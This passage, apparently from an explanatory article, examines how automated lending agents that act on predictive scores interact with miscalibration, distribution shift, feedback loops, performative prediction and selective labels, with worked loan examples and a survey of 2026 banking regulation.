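# AI agents that act on predictive models: how feedback loops, distribution shift and miscalibration carry over

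## What it means for an agent to act on a prediction

A predictive model is a formula for estimating an outcome in a new case, usually fitted by a computer to past cases. Banks use predictive models to estimate whether a borrower will default, and video sites use them to estimate whether a viewer will keep watching. For a long time, a person typically read the estimate and decided what to do. Software now makes many of those decisions itself. The models have well-known weaknesses: their probabilities can be wrong, the world can change until it no longer matches the data they were fitted to, and decisions based on them can change or hide the data that would have exposed their errors. People disagree about what happens to these weaknesses when software acts on the estimates directly, and language models that can take actions have given the disagreement a new form.

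A model's *score* is the number it returns for one case. The scores here are probabilities. If the model is right, an applicant with a score of 12% has a 12% chance of defaulting. A higher score therefore means a riskier borrower, unlike in the three-digit credit scores used in the US. An *agent* is any automated system that uses a score to choose and take actions. This includes both a single line of code that declines every applicant above a cutoff and a language model with a login to the bank's systems. The agent's *policy* is the full mapping from its inputs to its actions.

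Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, set out the whole chain in symbols. Each applicant has a real capacity to repay, θ, which the lender cannot observe. The lender can observe features x, such as past borrowing, which are imperfect proxies for θ. The model f turns x into a prediction ŷ, and a decision rule h turns the prediction into a decision d. The true outcome y arrives later, and the pair (x, y) can go into the data for the next version of the model. The model and the decision rule are separate, so one can be good while the other is bad. For example, a lender with an accurate default model can still lose money if it sets a poor cutoff for approving loans.

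### Three ways to connect a score to an action

Traditionally, a person sees the model's score. A loan officer who sees a score of 12% can also read the file, phone the applicant's employer, or remember that the town's biggest factory closed last week. In Pagan and colleagues' notation, the officer's rule, which nobody could write down exactly, takes in the features, the prediction, and outside information z.

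A fixed rule uses much less information. It is usually a threshold, d = 1 if and only if ŷ ≥ ȳ, where ŷ is the predicted chance of repayment and ȳ is the cutoff. The decision depends only on this comparison, so news about the factory affects it only if the news has already changed the features. But the policy is short enough to audit, and anyone can work out in advance what it will do with a given applicant.

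A language-model agent is built on a large language model, works in steps and can call other software. When it calls a predictive model as a tool, it receives the score as text and carries on from there. The experiment in *When the Tool Decides* (2026) is a small, clean example. It gave a language-model agent a trained, frozen graph neural network as a tool. This kind of model classifies items partly by their links to other items. Each call returned a predicted label with a confidence figure, an anomaly score, and probabilities for links to neighbouring items. The agent could make up to six tool calls per question. It was instructed to consult the tools before answering, but could decide how to use the replies.

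Such an agent can also have more options than yes or no. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination in agents' decisions, language models act as automated loan underwriters that must approve or decline an application and set an interest-rate tier from 1 to 5. In one version, the model may first ask for one more piece of information, such as a reference check. An agent with these options is closer to the loan officer than to the cutoff. But its policy depends on both the language model's weights and a paragraph of instructions, so unless the instructions state a cutoff, the only way to find it is to run many applicants through the model and observe its decisions.

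It is not always clear whether a person or a fixed rule decides how a bank acts on a prediction. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks between May and August 2025 and concluded that a "human in the loop" remained central to their processes. But the ECB also notes in *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025) that in some cases the human only explained the credit decision to customers who asked. In those cases, a fixed rule made the decision.

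### A loan at 12%

Take a lender that earns $100 on each loan the borrower repays and loses $600 on each default. If an applicant's chance of default is p, the expected profit on the loan, in dollars, is

100 × (1 − p) − 600 × p = 100 − 700p

The expected profit is positive when p is below 100/700, about 14.3%, so the agent lends below that cutoff and declines above it. In general, if a good loan gains G and a bad one loses L, the cutoff is G / (G + L). The formula assumes that the lender cares only about average profit and has the money to fund every worthwhile loan. A lender that could not survive a run of bad loans would use a lower cutoff.

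Applicants with a 12% predicted chance of default qualify for a loan. If that prediction is right, a thousand such loans earn the lender $88,000 from 880 repayments and lose $72,000 on 120 defaults, for a profit of $16 a loan. If 18% of the applicants default instead, the loans earn $82,000 and lose $108,000. The lender then loses $26 a loan and would have done better to reject all of these applicants.

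The same six-point error in a quarterly risk report would cost nothing until somebody acted on it. Even when an agent does act, many six-point errors don't change the decision. Applicants with a score of 5% who really default at a rate of 11% are still worth lending to, though the expected profit is $23 a loan instead of the $65 the score implied. Applicants with a score of 30% who really default at 36% are not worth lending to at either rate. Errors are expensive when the score and the true rate fall on opposite sides of the 14.3% cutoff. The cost per applicant is then $700 times the distance between the true rate and the cutoff.

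Overestimating risk also costs the lender money. If an applicant's predicted default risk is 16% but the true risk is 10%, the agent declines and the lender forgoes $30 per applicant. This loss never appears in the accounts. Because the declined applicants never received loans, the lender doesn't learn that most of them would have repaid. Researchers call this problem *selective labels*.

### Miscalibration, shift and feedback

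A model is *calibrated* when its probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 12% of the cases with a score of 12% should end in default. In symbols, P(y = 1 | score = s) = s for every score s, where y = 1 means a default. *Miscalibration* is any departure from this, such as a default rate of 18% among cases with a score of 12%.

To measure it, an analyst sorts past cases into bins by score and compares the average score in each bin with the share of cases that actually defaulted. The usual one-number summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives fuller bins more weight:

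ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |default rate in bin b − average score in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b and n is the total.

This summary can be quite misleading for an agent. Suppose two lenders each have 10,000 applicants. At the first, 9,000 applicants have exactly accurate scores, and the other 1,000 have a score of 12% but default at 18%. The calibration error is 0.6 percentage points, and the lender loses $26,000 on loans it should not have made. At the second, every applicant has a score of 5%, but the true default rate is 7%. The calibration error is larger, at 2 percentage points, but every lending decision is correct.

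Checking calibration also takes time. With 100 loans and a true default rate of 12%, luck typically moves the observed rate by about three points in either direction, so 18 defaults would be suspicious but not conclusive. A thousand loans would settle the question, but each has to run long enough for a default to show up. Calibration also doesn't measure how well a model distinguishes risky applicants from safe ones. If 10% of all applicants default, a model that returns 10% for everybody is perfectly calibrated, and the agent in the example would use it to lend to everyone.

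*Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is now used on, or P_train(x, y) ≠ P_now(x, y). Sometimes the mix of applicants changes, as when the lender starts advertising to the self-employed but its training data included few of them. In other cases the applicants look the same but the link between their features and default changes. Applicants with a particular income and borrowing history might default 12% of the time in a good year and 18% in a recession, while the model predicts 12% in both. Shift can therefore make a calibrated model miscalibrated, and checking the model against loans from the good year won't reveal the problem.

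A *feedback loop* is a cycle in which actions based on a model's outputs alter its later inputs, labels or training data. If D(t) is the data at time t and d(t) the decisions, then D(t+1) depends on d(t) as well as on D(t). From a review of 24 papers, Pagan and colleagues sort these loops by the part of the chain that the decision affects:

- *Sampling loop.* The decision changes who turns up. Members of a group that a college has mostly rejected may stop applying.
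- *Individual loop.* The decision changes the person, as when a news recommender shifts a reader's opinions.
- *Feature loop.* The decision changes what others can measure about the person. A borrower who gets a loan and repays it ends up with a better credit score.
- *Model loop.* The decision controls which cases enter the training data. A lender sees repayment only from people it lent to.
- *Outcome loop.* The decision changes the outcome itself. A lender that charges a risky-looking borrower a higher interest rate makes default more likely.

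The outcome loop can make an inaccurate score look calibrated. Suppose a borrower would default with probability 12% on normal terms, the model returns 18%, and the lender raises the interest rate until the chance of default reaches 18%. The score now looks calibrated. Research on *performative prediction* deals with cases like this, where deploying a model changes what it predicts. Pagan and colleagues found that feedback loops can perpetuate or reinforce a model's biases, but can also reduce them. Retraining creates a model loop only if the new data depend on the lender's own decisions.

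### Where agents act on scores in 2026

Regulators' surveys mostly show agents assisting with decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received replies from 196 firms, of which 105 answered the detailed questions about AI agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 used agents for decision support, 46% had agents that carried out actions within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, with some firms in more than one group. Only 2% had broadly autonomous agents. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive steps such as approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. Only around half reported ongoing monitoring of their AI systems, which is how a firm would notice distribution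 shift.

Those figures probably understate how often software acts on a score, because few people would call an old-fashioned scorecard with a cutoff an "AI agent". In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of individual uses of AI involved some degree of automated decision-making and about 2% were fully autonomous, according to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*.

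Ten of the 13 banks at the ECB's workshops used AI for credit scoring. People made the decisions except on small retail loans, where the banks automated decisions "sometimes" according to one slide of the ECB's summary and "often" according to another. None used generative AI to score credit, and none let a model keep learning after deployment. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) caution against generalising from so small a sample in *AI’s impact on banking*.

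Few US banks automated business lending decisions in 2022. The FDIC's *Small Business Lending Survey* (2024), which uses data from that year, found that one bank in ten had a credit-scoring system that could partly or fully automate underwriting for some loans other than credit cards. Only 3% used such a system to approve loans automatically, and fewer than 1% would do so for a $250,000 loan, according to deBanked's *Only 10% of Banks Have a Credit-Scoring System* (2024). Evidence from 2026 is patchier and comes from the trade press. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes AI tools that score business borrowers and draft loan memos, often at banks that have not updated their own rules.

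Mortgage software has gone further, at least according to its marketing. PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026) describes MAYA, an agent from the software company Tavant that can write a pre-approval letter for a particular buyer and amount from a single prompt, though the letter does not itself grant a loan.

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 52% of responding financial firms worldwide were adopting agentic AI, with 23% of all respondents at a mature stage, and that 54% were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling. Neither figure measures how many firms let an agent act on a credit score. So fixed rules for deciding small loans are well documented, while language-model agents that use a credit model as a tool are, for now, mostly a prospect. The FCA expects this to change,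 and its report *The Mills Review* describes firms as already moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them.

### Four views

One view is that a calibrated, regularly retrained model is enough: if the 12% estimate is accurate and stays accurate, the lender can simply apply its cutoff. Critics reply that acting on predictions distorts the data behind them, so the lender retrains on data skewed by its own decisions. Others object to the step from prediction to action, because an agent cannot infer from a 12% chance of default on today's terms what a smaller loan or a lower rate would do. Still others would have the agent account for the prediction's uncertainty when it acts, and lend less or call in a person when the 12% might easily be 18%. Much of the disagreement is about facts: whether new data correct an old error or entrench it, whether fast feedback helps, whether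 probabilities stay reliable once an agent uses them to select cases and conditions change, and whether a language model that receives a bad score will flag it as doubtful or simply pass it on.

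## The view that a calibrated, regularly retrained model is enough

The argument for this view is that the model and the agent have separate jobs. The model estimates how likely each outcome is. The agent works out what each action would gain or lose under each outcome, then uses the estimates to pick the best action. If the estimates are right, the agent only has to do arithmetic, so a lender with money to spend on improvements should spend it on the model.

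The argument can be made exact. Let u(a, y) be the lender's payoff from action a when the outcome is y, with y = 1 for a default. For an applicant with score s, the expected payoff is

s × u(a, 1) + (1 − s) × u(a, 0)

and the agent takes the action with the highest value. If the model is calibrated, the formula gives the true average payoff for all applicants with that score. No other rule that uses only the score can do better. The agent needs no information about how the model works or what data went into it.

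Separating prediction from decision has practical advantages. A lender whose funding costs rise can adjust its cutoff the same day without changing the model. Two lenders with different costs can buy the same score and apply different cutoffs. Predictions are also easier to check than decisions, because a lender can see whether a loan defaults but not how the same borrower would have fared under a different decision.

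Improving the model helps even when the agent stays the same. Suppose a lender gains $100 on a good loan and loses $600 on a bad one. With a calibrated model that predicts a 10% chance of default for every applicant, the lender earns an average of $30 per applicant. Suppose a better model splits the same people into a half that defaults at 4% and a half that defaults at 16%. Using the same one-line cutoff rule, the lender declines the riskier half and earns an average of $72 on each of the others, or $36 per applicant.

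On this view, the remaining work is to maintain the model. *Recalibration* replaces each score with the default rate the lender has observed at that score. If applicants with a score of 12% default at 18%, the software returns 18% for them from then on, and they are declined because 18% is above the old cutoff of 14.3%. Recalibration takes relatively little data and normally doesn't change the ranking of applicants. When the ranking is wrong, for example because self-employed applicants have become safer than salaried ones, the lender has to retrain the model, which means fitting the whole formula again.

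Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) marked out where the argument applies in *Prediction Policy Problems*. A policymaker who is considering a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Somebody who is considering an umbrella needs only a forecast, because umbrellas don't affect the weather. If π is the payoff, x the action and y the outcome, the value of a little more x is

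dπ/dx = ∂π/∂x + (∂π/∂y) × (∂y/∂x)

The first term is the direct value of the action, which depends on the outcome and so requires a prediction. The last factor, ∂y/∂x, is the effect of the action on the outcome. Carrying an umbrella does not affect whether it rains, so this factor is zero and prediction is enough. Approving or declining a loan on fixed terms is a similar decision, but setting the interest rate also affects the risk.

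### The bail study

The best-known evidence for this view comes from courts. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013, including 758,027 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant before trial. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to appear in court. This makes bail an unusually clean prediction problem, because jail is certain to prevent a missed court date and the uncertainty is about who would miss one if released.

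The researchers trained an algorithm on defendants whom judges had released, using the current charge, prior record and age as inputs. They simulated a policy that jailed people in order of predicted risk. With the same number of people in jail, the policy could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7%, from about 11.3 to 8.5 per 100 defendants. Or it could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. Judges had released almost half of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%.

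Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. The headline figures assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with similar files, which would be wrong if judges had spotted warning signs that weren't in the files. The researchers also ran a comparison that avoids this assumption, using the fact that courts assigned cases to judges more or less at random and some judges were much more lenient than others. From the defendants whom lenient judges had released, the algorithm chose additional people to jail until the overall jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. The outcomes were known because all of these defendants had actually been released. The algorithm's choices prevented more failures to appear than the stricter judges' choices did.

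The result counts against the assumption that extra information must help a human decision-maker. Judges saw the defendants in person, much as a loan officer can phone an employer, but they still ranked risk worse than a formula based on the case file. However, this was a simulation on past cases, so no judge or defendant saw the scores or could react to them.

### When the prediction changes the outcome

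People do react to predictions. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible, because publishing a forecast would change what people did and so make the forecast wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast. On a graph of outcome against forecast, both on a scale from 0 to 1, the curve must then cross the diagonal, where the outcome equals the forecast.

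That proof shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but gives no practical way to find one. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, showed that ordinary retraining can find it. They write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that appears once the model is in use. D is the *distribution map*: put in a model, and out comes the data that its use produces. The *loss* ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model fits a case z. In *repeated risk minimisation*, the developer repeatedly fits a new model to the data that the last one produced:

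θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ(t))

A *performatively stable* model is one that this procedure leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model whenever εβ/γ < 1. The three symbols are:

- **ε**, the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by a distance r, the distributions they produce differ by at most εr. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one into the other.
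- **β**, the smoothness of the loss. It caps how fast the loss's slope, which the fitting procedure follows, can change as the data or the parameters change.
- **γ**, the curvature of the loss. A high γ means that the loss rises steeply on either side of the best parameters, so a small change in the data can't move the best fit far.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by εβ/γ or less. A small ratio therefore means quick convergence.

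To illustrate the theorem, suppose a group of similar borrowers would default at a rate of 10% on the lender's cheapest terms. The lender charges more when it predicts more risk, and the higher charges cause more defaults. If the model predicts a default rate of θ for the group, the real rate is 10% + 0.5θ. The first model, trained on loans made on the cheapest terms, predicts 10%.

| Model | Predicted default rate | Default rate once in use |
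|---|---|---|
| Original | 10% | 15% |
| After 1 retraining | 15% | 17.5% |
| After 2 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| After 3 | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| Limit | 20% | 20% |

With squared error as the loss, β and γ both equal 2, and ε is 0.5. The ratio is therefore 0.5, so each retraining halves the remaining gap. After seven rounds, the prediction is within 0.1 percentage points of 20%.

Retraining did correct the model's calibration. The original model was off by five percentage points as soon as the lender used it, and routine retraining removed the error without anybody having to understand the feedback. But the model is now accurate about a default rate that its own use has doubled, from 10% to 20%. On the cheapest terms, the lender would have earned an average of $30 a loan at the 10% rate, gaining its usual $100 on each loan repaid and losing $600 on each default. At the 20% rate, it has to charge borrowers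 more, making $187.50 on each one who repays, to earn the same $30.

### Stable and best are different things

Perdomo and colleagues distinguish a stable model from a *performatively optimal* one, which has the lowest loss on the data that its own predictions help produce. In the loan example, a model that predicts a default rate of θ, written as a fraction, has an average squared error of 0.1 + 0.3θ on its own data. The stable model predicts 20% and has an error of 0.16. The performatively optimal model predicts 0% and has an error of only 0.10, even though 10% of its borrowers default. It is badly calibrated, but its prediction leads the lender to offer the cheapest terms, which lowers the error by reducing defaults.

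Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this second route to a low error *steering*, as opposed to *learning*. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is an upper bound on how fast the loss can change with the outcome, so the two are close when feedback is weak. In the loan example L is 1, so the theorem allows a gap of up to 50 percentage points. The actual gap is 20 points, which is still large for a lender with a cutoff at 14.3%.

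Data from the stable model won't reveal the problem either. The lender predicts 20% and observes 20%, so it has no reason to look further. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

The path to the stable point is more informative than the point itself. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied models whose real outcome is a fixed part plus b times the prediction, as in the loan example. The stable prediction is then the fixed part divided by 1 − b, here 10% / (1 − 0.5) = 20%. Two retrainings are enough to find b, which is the second change in the prediction divided by the first. The prediction rose by 5 points and then by 2.5, so b is 2.5/5 = 0.5. The lender can then work out that the fixed part is 10% and that its own pricing causes the rest. This is probably the best reply to the objection that retraining hides the harm, since a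 lender that keeps its old models can calculate how much of the risk it has created.

A small change in the economy can make this calculation badly wrong, though. Suppose a mild recession lifts the fixed part from 10% to 12% between the two retrainings. The predictions now go from 10% to 15% to 19.5%, so b appears to be 0.9 and the projected stable rate is 60%, when the correct figure is 24%. Hardt notes that the method fails in general when the environment drifts between rounds. The method also needs default data for every type of applicant, and a lender that declines some types altogether won't have that data.

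If each point of predicted risk added 1.2 points of real risk, plain retraining would push the prediction up until it hit 100%. Hardt also shows that a penalty on large predictions can stop this climb, however strong the feedback. With a penalty weight of 1, the prediction settles at 12.5%, but the real default rate is then 25%. In Hardt's basic model, where feedback is equally strong for everybody, the penalty shrinks all predictions by the same factor, which keeps applicants in the right order. But the probabilities are too low, so an agent that compares them with a cutoff would lend to people it should decline.

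### Cutoffs break the theorem

Retraining converges only if small changes in the model have small effects on the data. An agent with a cutoff violates this condition, because a tiny change in a score can turn a refusal into a loan. Perdomo and colleagues gave a toy example in which no stable model exists and retraining alternates between two answers forever.

Suppose a bank offers a payment holiday to existing borrowers whose predicted default risk is 14% or more. In one group of borrowers, 10% default with the holiday and 18% default without it. If the model predicts 18%, the bank offers the holiday, 10% default, and the retrained model predicts 10%. The bank then stops offering the holiday, 18% default, and the next model predicts 18% again. Each model fits the previous round's data well but is wrong about the next round.

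Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, call the smoothness condition "patently false in practice", because doctors, schools and others routinely act on cutoffs. They propose that the bank keep several models and draw one at random for each prediction. However predictions affect outcomes, some mixture of models is stable, meaning that no single model would fit the pooled data better. Their new algorithm needs far fewer trial deployments than earlier methods. The number grows roughly in proportion to the model's parameter count, and only slowly as the bank demands more precision. Fewer trials would matter to a bank, because each one means waiting for loans to run.

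In the payment-holiday example, a stable mixture gives half the borrowers a score of exactly 14% and the other half a score slightly below 14%. Half get the holiday, and 14% default overall. An analyst who rounds scores to the nearest percentage point would find perfect calibration. But the chance of default is 10% for borrowers with the holiday and 18% for those without it, so no borrower has a 14% chance. The bank would also have to explain to customers with identical files why a random draw decided who got help.

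### Always achievable, often undesirable

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) answered Morgenstern's question in favour of the forecasters, at least where predictions change outcomes but not people's recorded features. Perdomo proved that a developer can always find an accurate predictor efficiently, even if small changes in the predictions cause abrupt changes in outcomes. Accurate here means *multicalibrated*, which requires the probabilities to match the observed frequencies both overall and within each of a long list of subgroups. The method takes an algorithm that stays calibrated on any sequence of cases, even one chosen by an adversary, and combines its successive outputs into one randomised predictor. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, about as fast as when predictions don't affect outcomes.

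The same paper shows that a predictor can pass every such test and still have the highest possible error of any model, when each model is judged on the outcomes it brings about. As an extreme example, suppose outcomes follow the forecast, so that a borrower with a score of 50% defaults half the time and one with a score of 0% never defaults. A model that returns 50% for everybody is then perfectly calibrated in every subgroup, but it gives the lender no information about who will default, and it causes half of the borrowers to do so. A model that returns 0% for everybody is equally well calibrated and causes no defaults.

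Critics who argue that feedback makes accurate prediction impossible are therefore wrong, but feedback does limit what calibration shows, which matters more. An agent can rely on calibrated scores to calculate payoffs if there is no feedback. With feedback, many different models may be calibrated, each about the world it creates, so calibration is not enough to decide which one to use. The formula at the start of this section assumed that the chance of default stays at s whatever the agent does. If the lender's action changes that chance, the lender has to know by how much.

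One possible repair is to change the loss function, which Perdomo points out can reward good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts, for instance by penalising every default. This may well be the right thing to do, but it abandons the separation between prediction and decision, because the lender's goals are now inside the model and the "prediction" is really a choice of action.

How much this matters in lending depends on the strength of the feedback, which the theory doesn't specify. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a credit-scoring simulator built on real borrower data, but they assumed a formula for how applicants would respond to the model. If each percentage point of predicted risk adds 0.05 points of real risk, the risk in the loan example settles at 10.5%, and a lender could reasonably ignore the feedback. The theory also assumes that the lender sees the outcome in every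 case, but a lender can't see whether an applicant it declined would have repaid. A model that passes its calibration tests can still be miscalibrated on the cases an agent selects.

### How regulators divide the score from the agent

US banking guidance separates prediction from action in much the same way. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced the model risk guidance that US banks had followed since 2011. Parts of the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, closely match the view in this section. The guidance advises banks to validate a model, generally before its first use, compare its outputs with real outcomes, monitor it as customers and markets change, and consider recalibrating or redeveloping it when performance slips.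 The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they do not enforce it.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank's own risk management should determine the controls for those systems. The definition of a model also excludes deterministic rule-based software that has no basis in statistical, economic or financial theory, and many simple approval cutoffs seem to fit that description. So the guidance plainly covers a conventional credit model that returns 12%, arguably doesn't cover a simple cutoff that uses the 12% to approve a loan, and certainly doesn't cover a language-model agent that reads the 12% and chooses the terms.

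In the guidance, the agencies define model risk to include harm from decisions based on a model's output, and they warn that a sound model can be high-risk if a bank misuses it. A validator who takes this seriously would ask what the agent does with the score. But the guidance describes in detail only tests of the model itself.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including agentic AI, "in the near future". The request was still only planned on July 9, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The OCC, which supervises national banks, then acted alone, announcing a framework for its own examiners on November 4 in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The OCC now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general,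 following a recent executive order.

The OCC (2026) framework, which covers credit decisions among other uses, advises examiners that a bank may classify risk by the consequences of failure, the degree of human oversight and how much agency the bank has given the system, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can initiate transactions could therefore count as riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. This departs from the idea that managing risk is mainly a matter of getting the model right. But the framework creates no new obligations for banks, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), and a footnote leaves conventional models under the April guidance. If a national bank's language-model agent calls a credit model, the April guidance therefore covers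 the score and the framework covers the agent. If the agent applies the 12% to a loan twice as large as any in the model's training data, the model's validation report can still show no problems. Both documents give an examiner grounds to object, the April guidance because it warns against using a model beyond its intended purpose, but somebody has to examine the two systems together to find the mismatch.

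European law can treat a score as a decision. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, sells lenders scores that estimate how likely a person is to pay what they owe. After a lender refused an applicant, known in the case as OQ, because of a poor score, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent.

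On December 7, 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing the score can itself be such a decision, if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned that counting only the lender's refusal would leave a gap in protection, because the applicant would have to ask the lender for an explanation that only the bureau could give.

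The result of the test therefore depends on how the recipient uses the score, and SCHUFA cannot settle it with any amount of validation. The same score could be a decision at a lender with a hard cutoff but only one input at a lender whose staff often overrule it.

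## The view that acting on predictions corrupts the data behind them

Retraining corrects a model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Critics argue that an agent's decisions can remove the evidence that would have exposed the model's errors. In lending, for example, those decisions influence who applies, whose outcomes the lender sees and sometimes the outcomes themselves.

*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, distinguishes direct feedback loops, in which a model influences the selection of its own future training data, from hidden ones, in which two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one system might choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews. A change to either affects what users click on, and so changes the other's data. The two systems can belong to different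 companies, as when two investment firms' models trade the same stocks. Both kinds of loop are harder to detect when models update infrequently and the effects build up slowly, as is normal in lending.

Hidden loops can start with what Sculley and colleagues call *undeclared consumers*, programs that use a model's output without its owners' knowledge. They also warn that correcting a miscalibrated score can harm a system that has adapted to the error. Suppose a lender's model underestimates default risk, giving a score of 12% when the true risk is 18%. The team running the lending agent compensates by lowering the cutoff from 14.3% to 9.5%. If the modelling team then recalibrates the scores without telling anyone, the agent will wrongly decline an applicant whose true risk and score are both 12%.

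Pagan and colleagues classify five kinds of feedback loop, which affect the data in different ways. Sampling and model loops, which influence who applies and whose outcomes the lender sees, can make the data unrepresentative. Feature and outcome loops, which influence credit records and repayments, can distort the measurements. An individual loop can leave the data accurate, but earlier decisions have changed the people the data describe. Some applicants also respond strategically, for instance by opening several credit lines to look safer without becoming better able to repay.

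### Declined applicants leave no evidence

The feedback loop is especially awkward because it hides errors in only one direction. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) explains this using bail, where a court sees outcomes only for the defendants it releases.

Suppose a lender with the usual 14.3% cutoff has a model that is wrong about two groups of 1,000 applicants. The first group has a score of 12% but a true default rate of 18%. The lender approves them, sees about 180 defaults instead of 120, and retrains the model. The group's score rises to 18%, so the lender starts declining them and the losses stop. The second group has a score of 16% but a true default rate of 10%. The lender declines them all, so it never sees whether they would have repaid. Their score stays at 16% however often the lender retrains, unless evidence from other borrowers changes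 it, and each new thousand applicants costs the lender $30,000 in lost profit.

Bad luck can have the same effect. Suppose the lender makes 100 loans to a new type of borrower whose true default rate is 10%. There is about a 7% chance that 15 or more will default, which would put the observed rate above the cutoff. The lender would then stop lending to these borrowers and never find out that it had been unlucky. If a group that really defaults at 18% has a lucky start, the lender keeps lending, and the additional loans reveal the true rate. Random error therefore tends to make the lender too cautious.

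*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes a lender in this position as stuck with a "self-fulfilling model". The lender's *regret*, the total profit it has lost compared with the best possible policy, grows forever. The paper's remedy is to add each new applicant to the training data with a made-up label of "repaid", retrain, and use the resulting model to decide whether to lend. If the lender has already seen many similar borrowers default, the made-up label barely changes the prediction. If it has little relevant data, the label can lead it to approve the loan, and it then learns whether the borrower repays. Under certain assumptions about the data, this method's regret grows only logarithmically.

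Competition between lenders doesn't necessarily correct a lender's mistaken estimate. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) models a mainstream bank that initially overestimates how uncertain lending to one group is. The bank declines the group, so it gets no repayment data and its estimate never changes. The group borrows from a subprime lender at a higher rate instead. This is an equilibrium because, given what they know, neither the lenders nor the borrowers have a reason to change what they do.

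Missing outcomes also make it hard to test a replacement for the current model. The bail study addressed this by using defendants whom lenient judges had released, a method that Lakkaraju and colleagues call *contraction*. A lender that gives every decision to one agent with one cutoff has no lenient decision-makers for such a test.

Another approach, proposed in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), is to fill gaps in the training data with consistent human decisions where the consistency seems to come from expertise. But a fixed rule is consistent whether or not it is right, so its refusals can't fill the gaps in the same way. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes a current case of the problem, in which evaluators have to judge a new system on data collected under the system it would replace.

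### Retraining on accepted applicants

In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examined how missing outcomes affect the theorem that retraining converges to a stable model when feedback is weak. They proved that a single round of retraining on accepted cases can put the model as far as possible from where complete data would have put it, even when the model has no effect on the population.

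Every applicant in the example would repay. There are two types, with x = −1 for 90% of applicants and x = 1 for the other 10%. The model has one parameter, θ, which can be anywhere from 0 to a maximum B. It predicts that an applicant will repay with probability

σ(θx) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θx))

The scores here are chances of repayment, so higher is safer, and the lender accepts anybody with a score of at least 50%. If B is 5, three possible models look like this:

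| θ | Score when x = 1 | Score when x = −1 | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 10% |

A lender that could see every outcome would choose θ to minimise the average loss over all applicants:

0.9 × log(1 + e^θ) + 0.1 × log(1 + e^(−θ))

This rises as θ increases from 0, because a higher θ gives a worse prediction for the 90%. The best model therefore has θ = 0, and the lender accepts everybody. But suppose the lender starts at θ = 0.1. It rejects the 90% and retrains on the other 10%, for whom the loss is only

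log(1 + e^(−θ))

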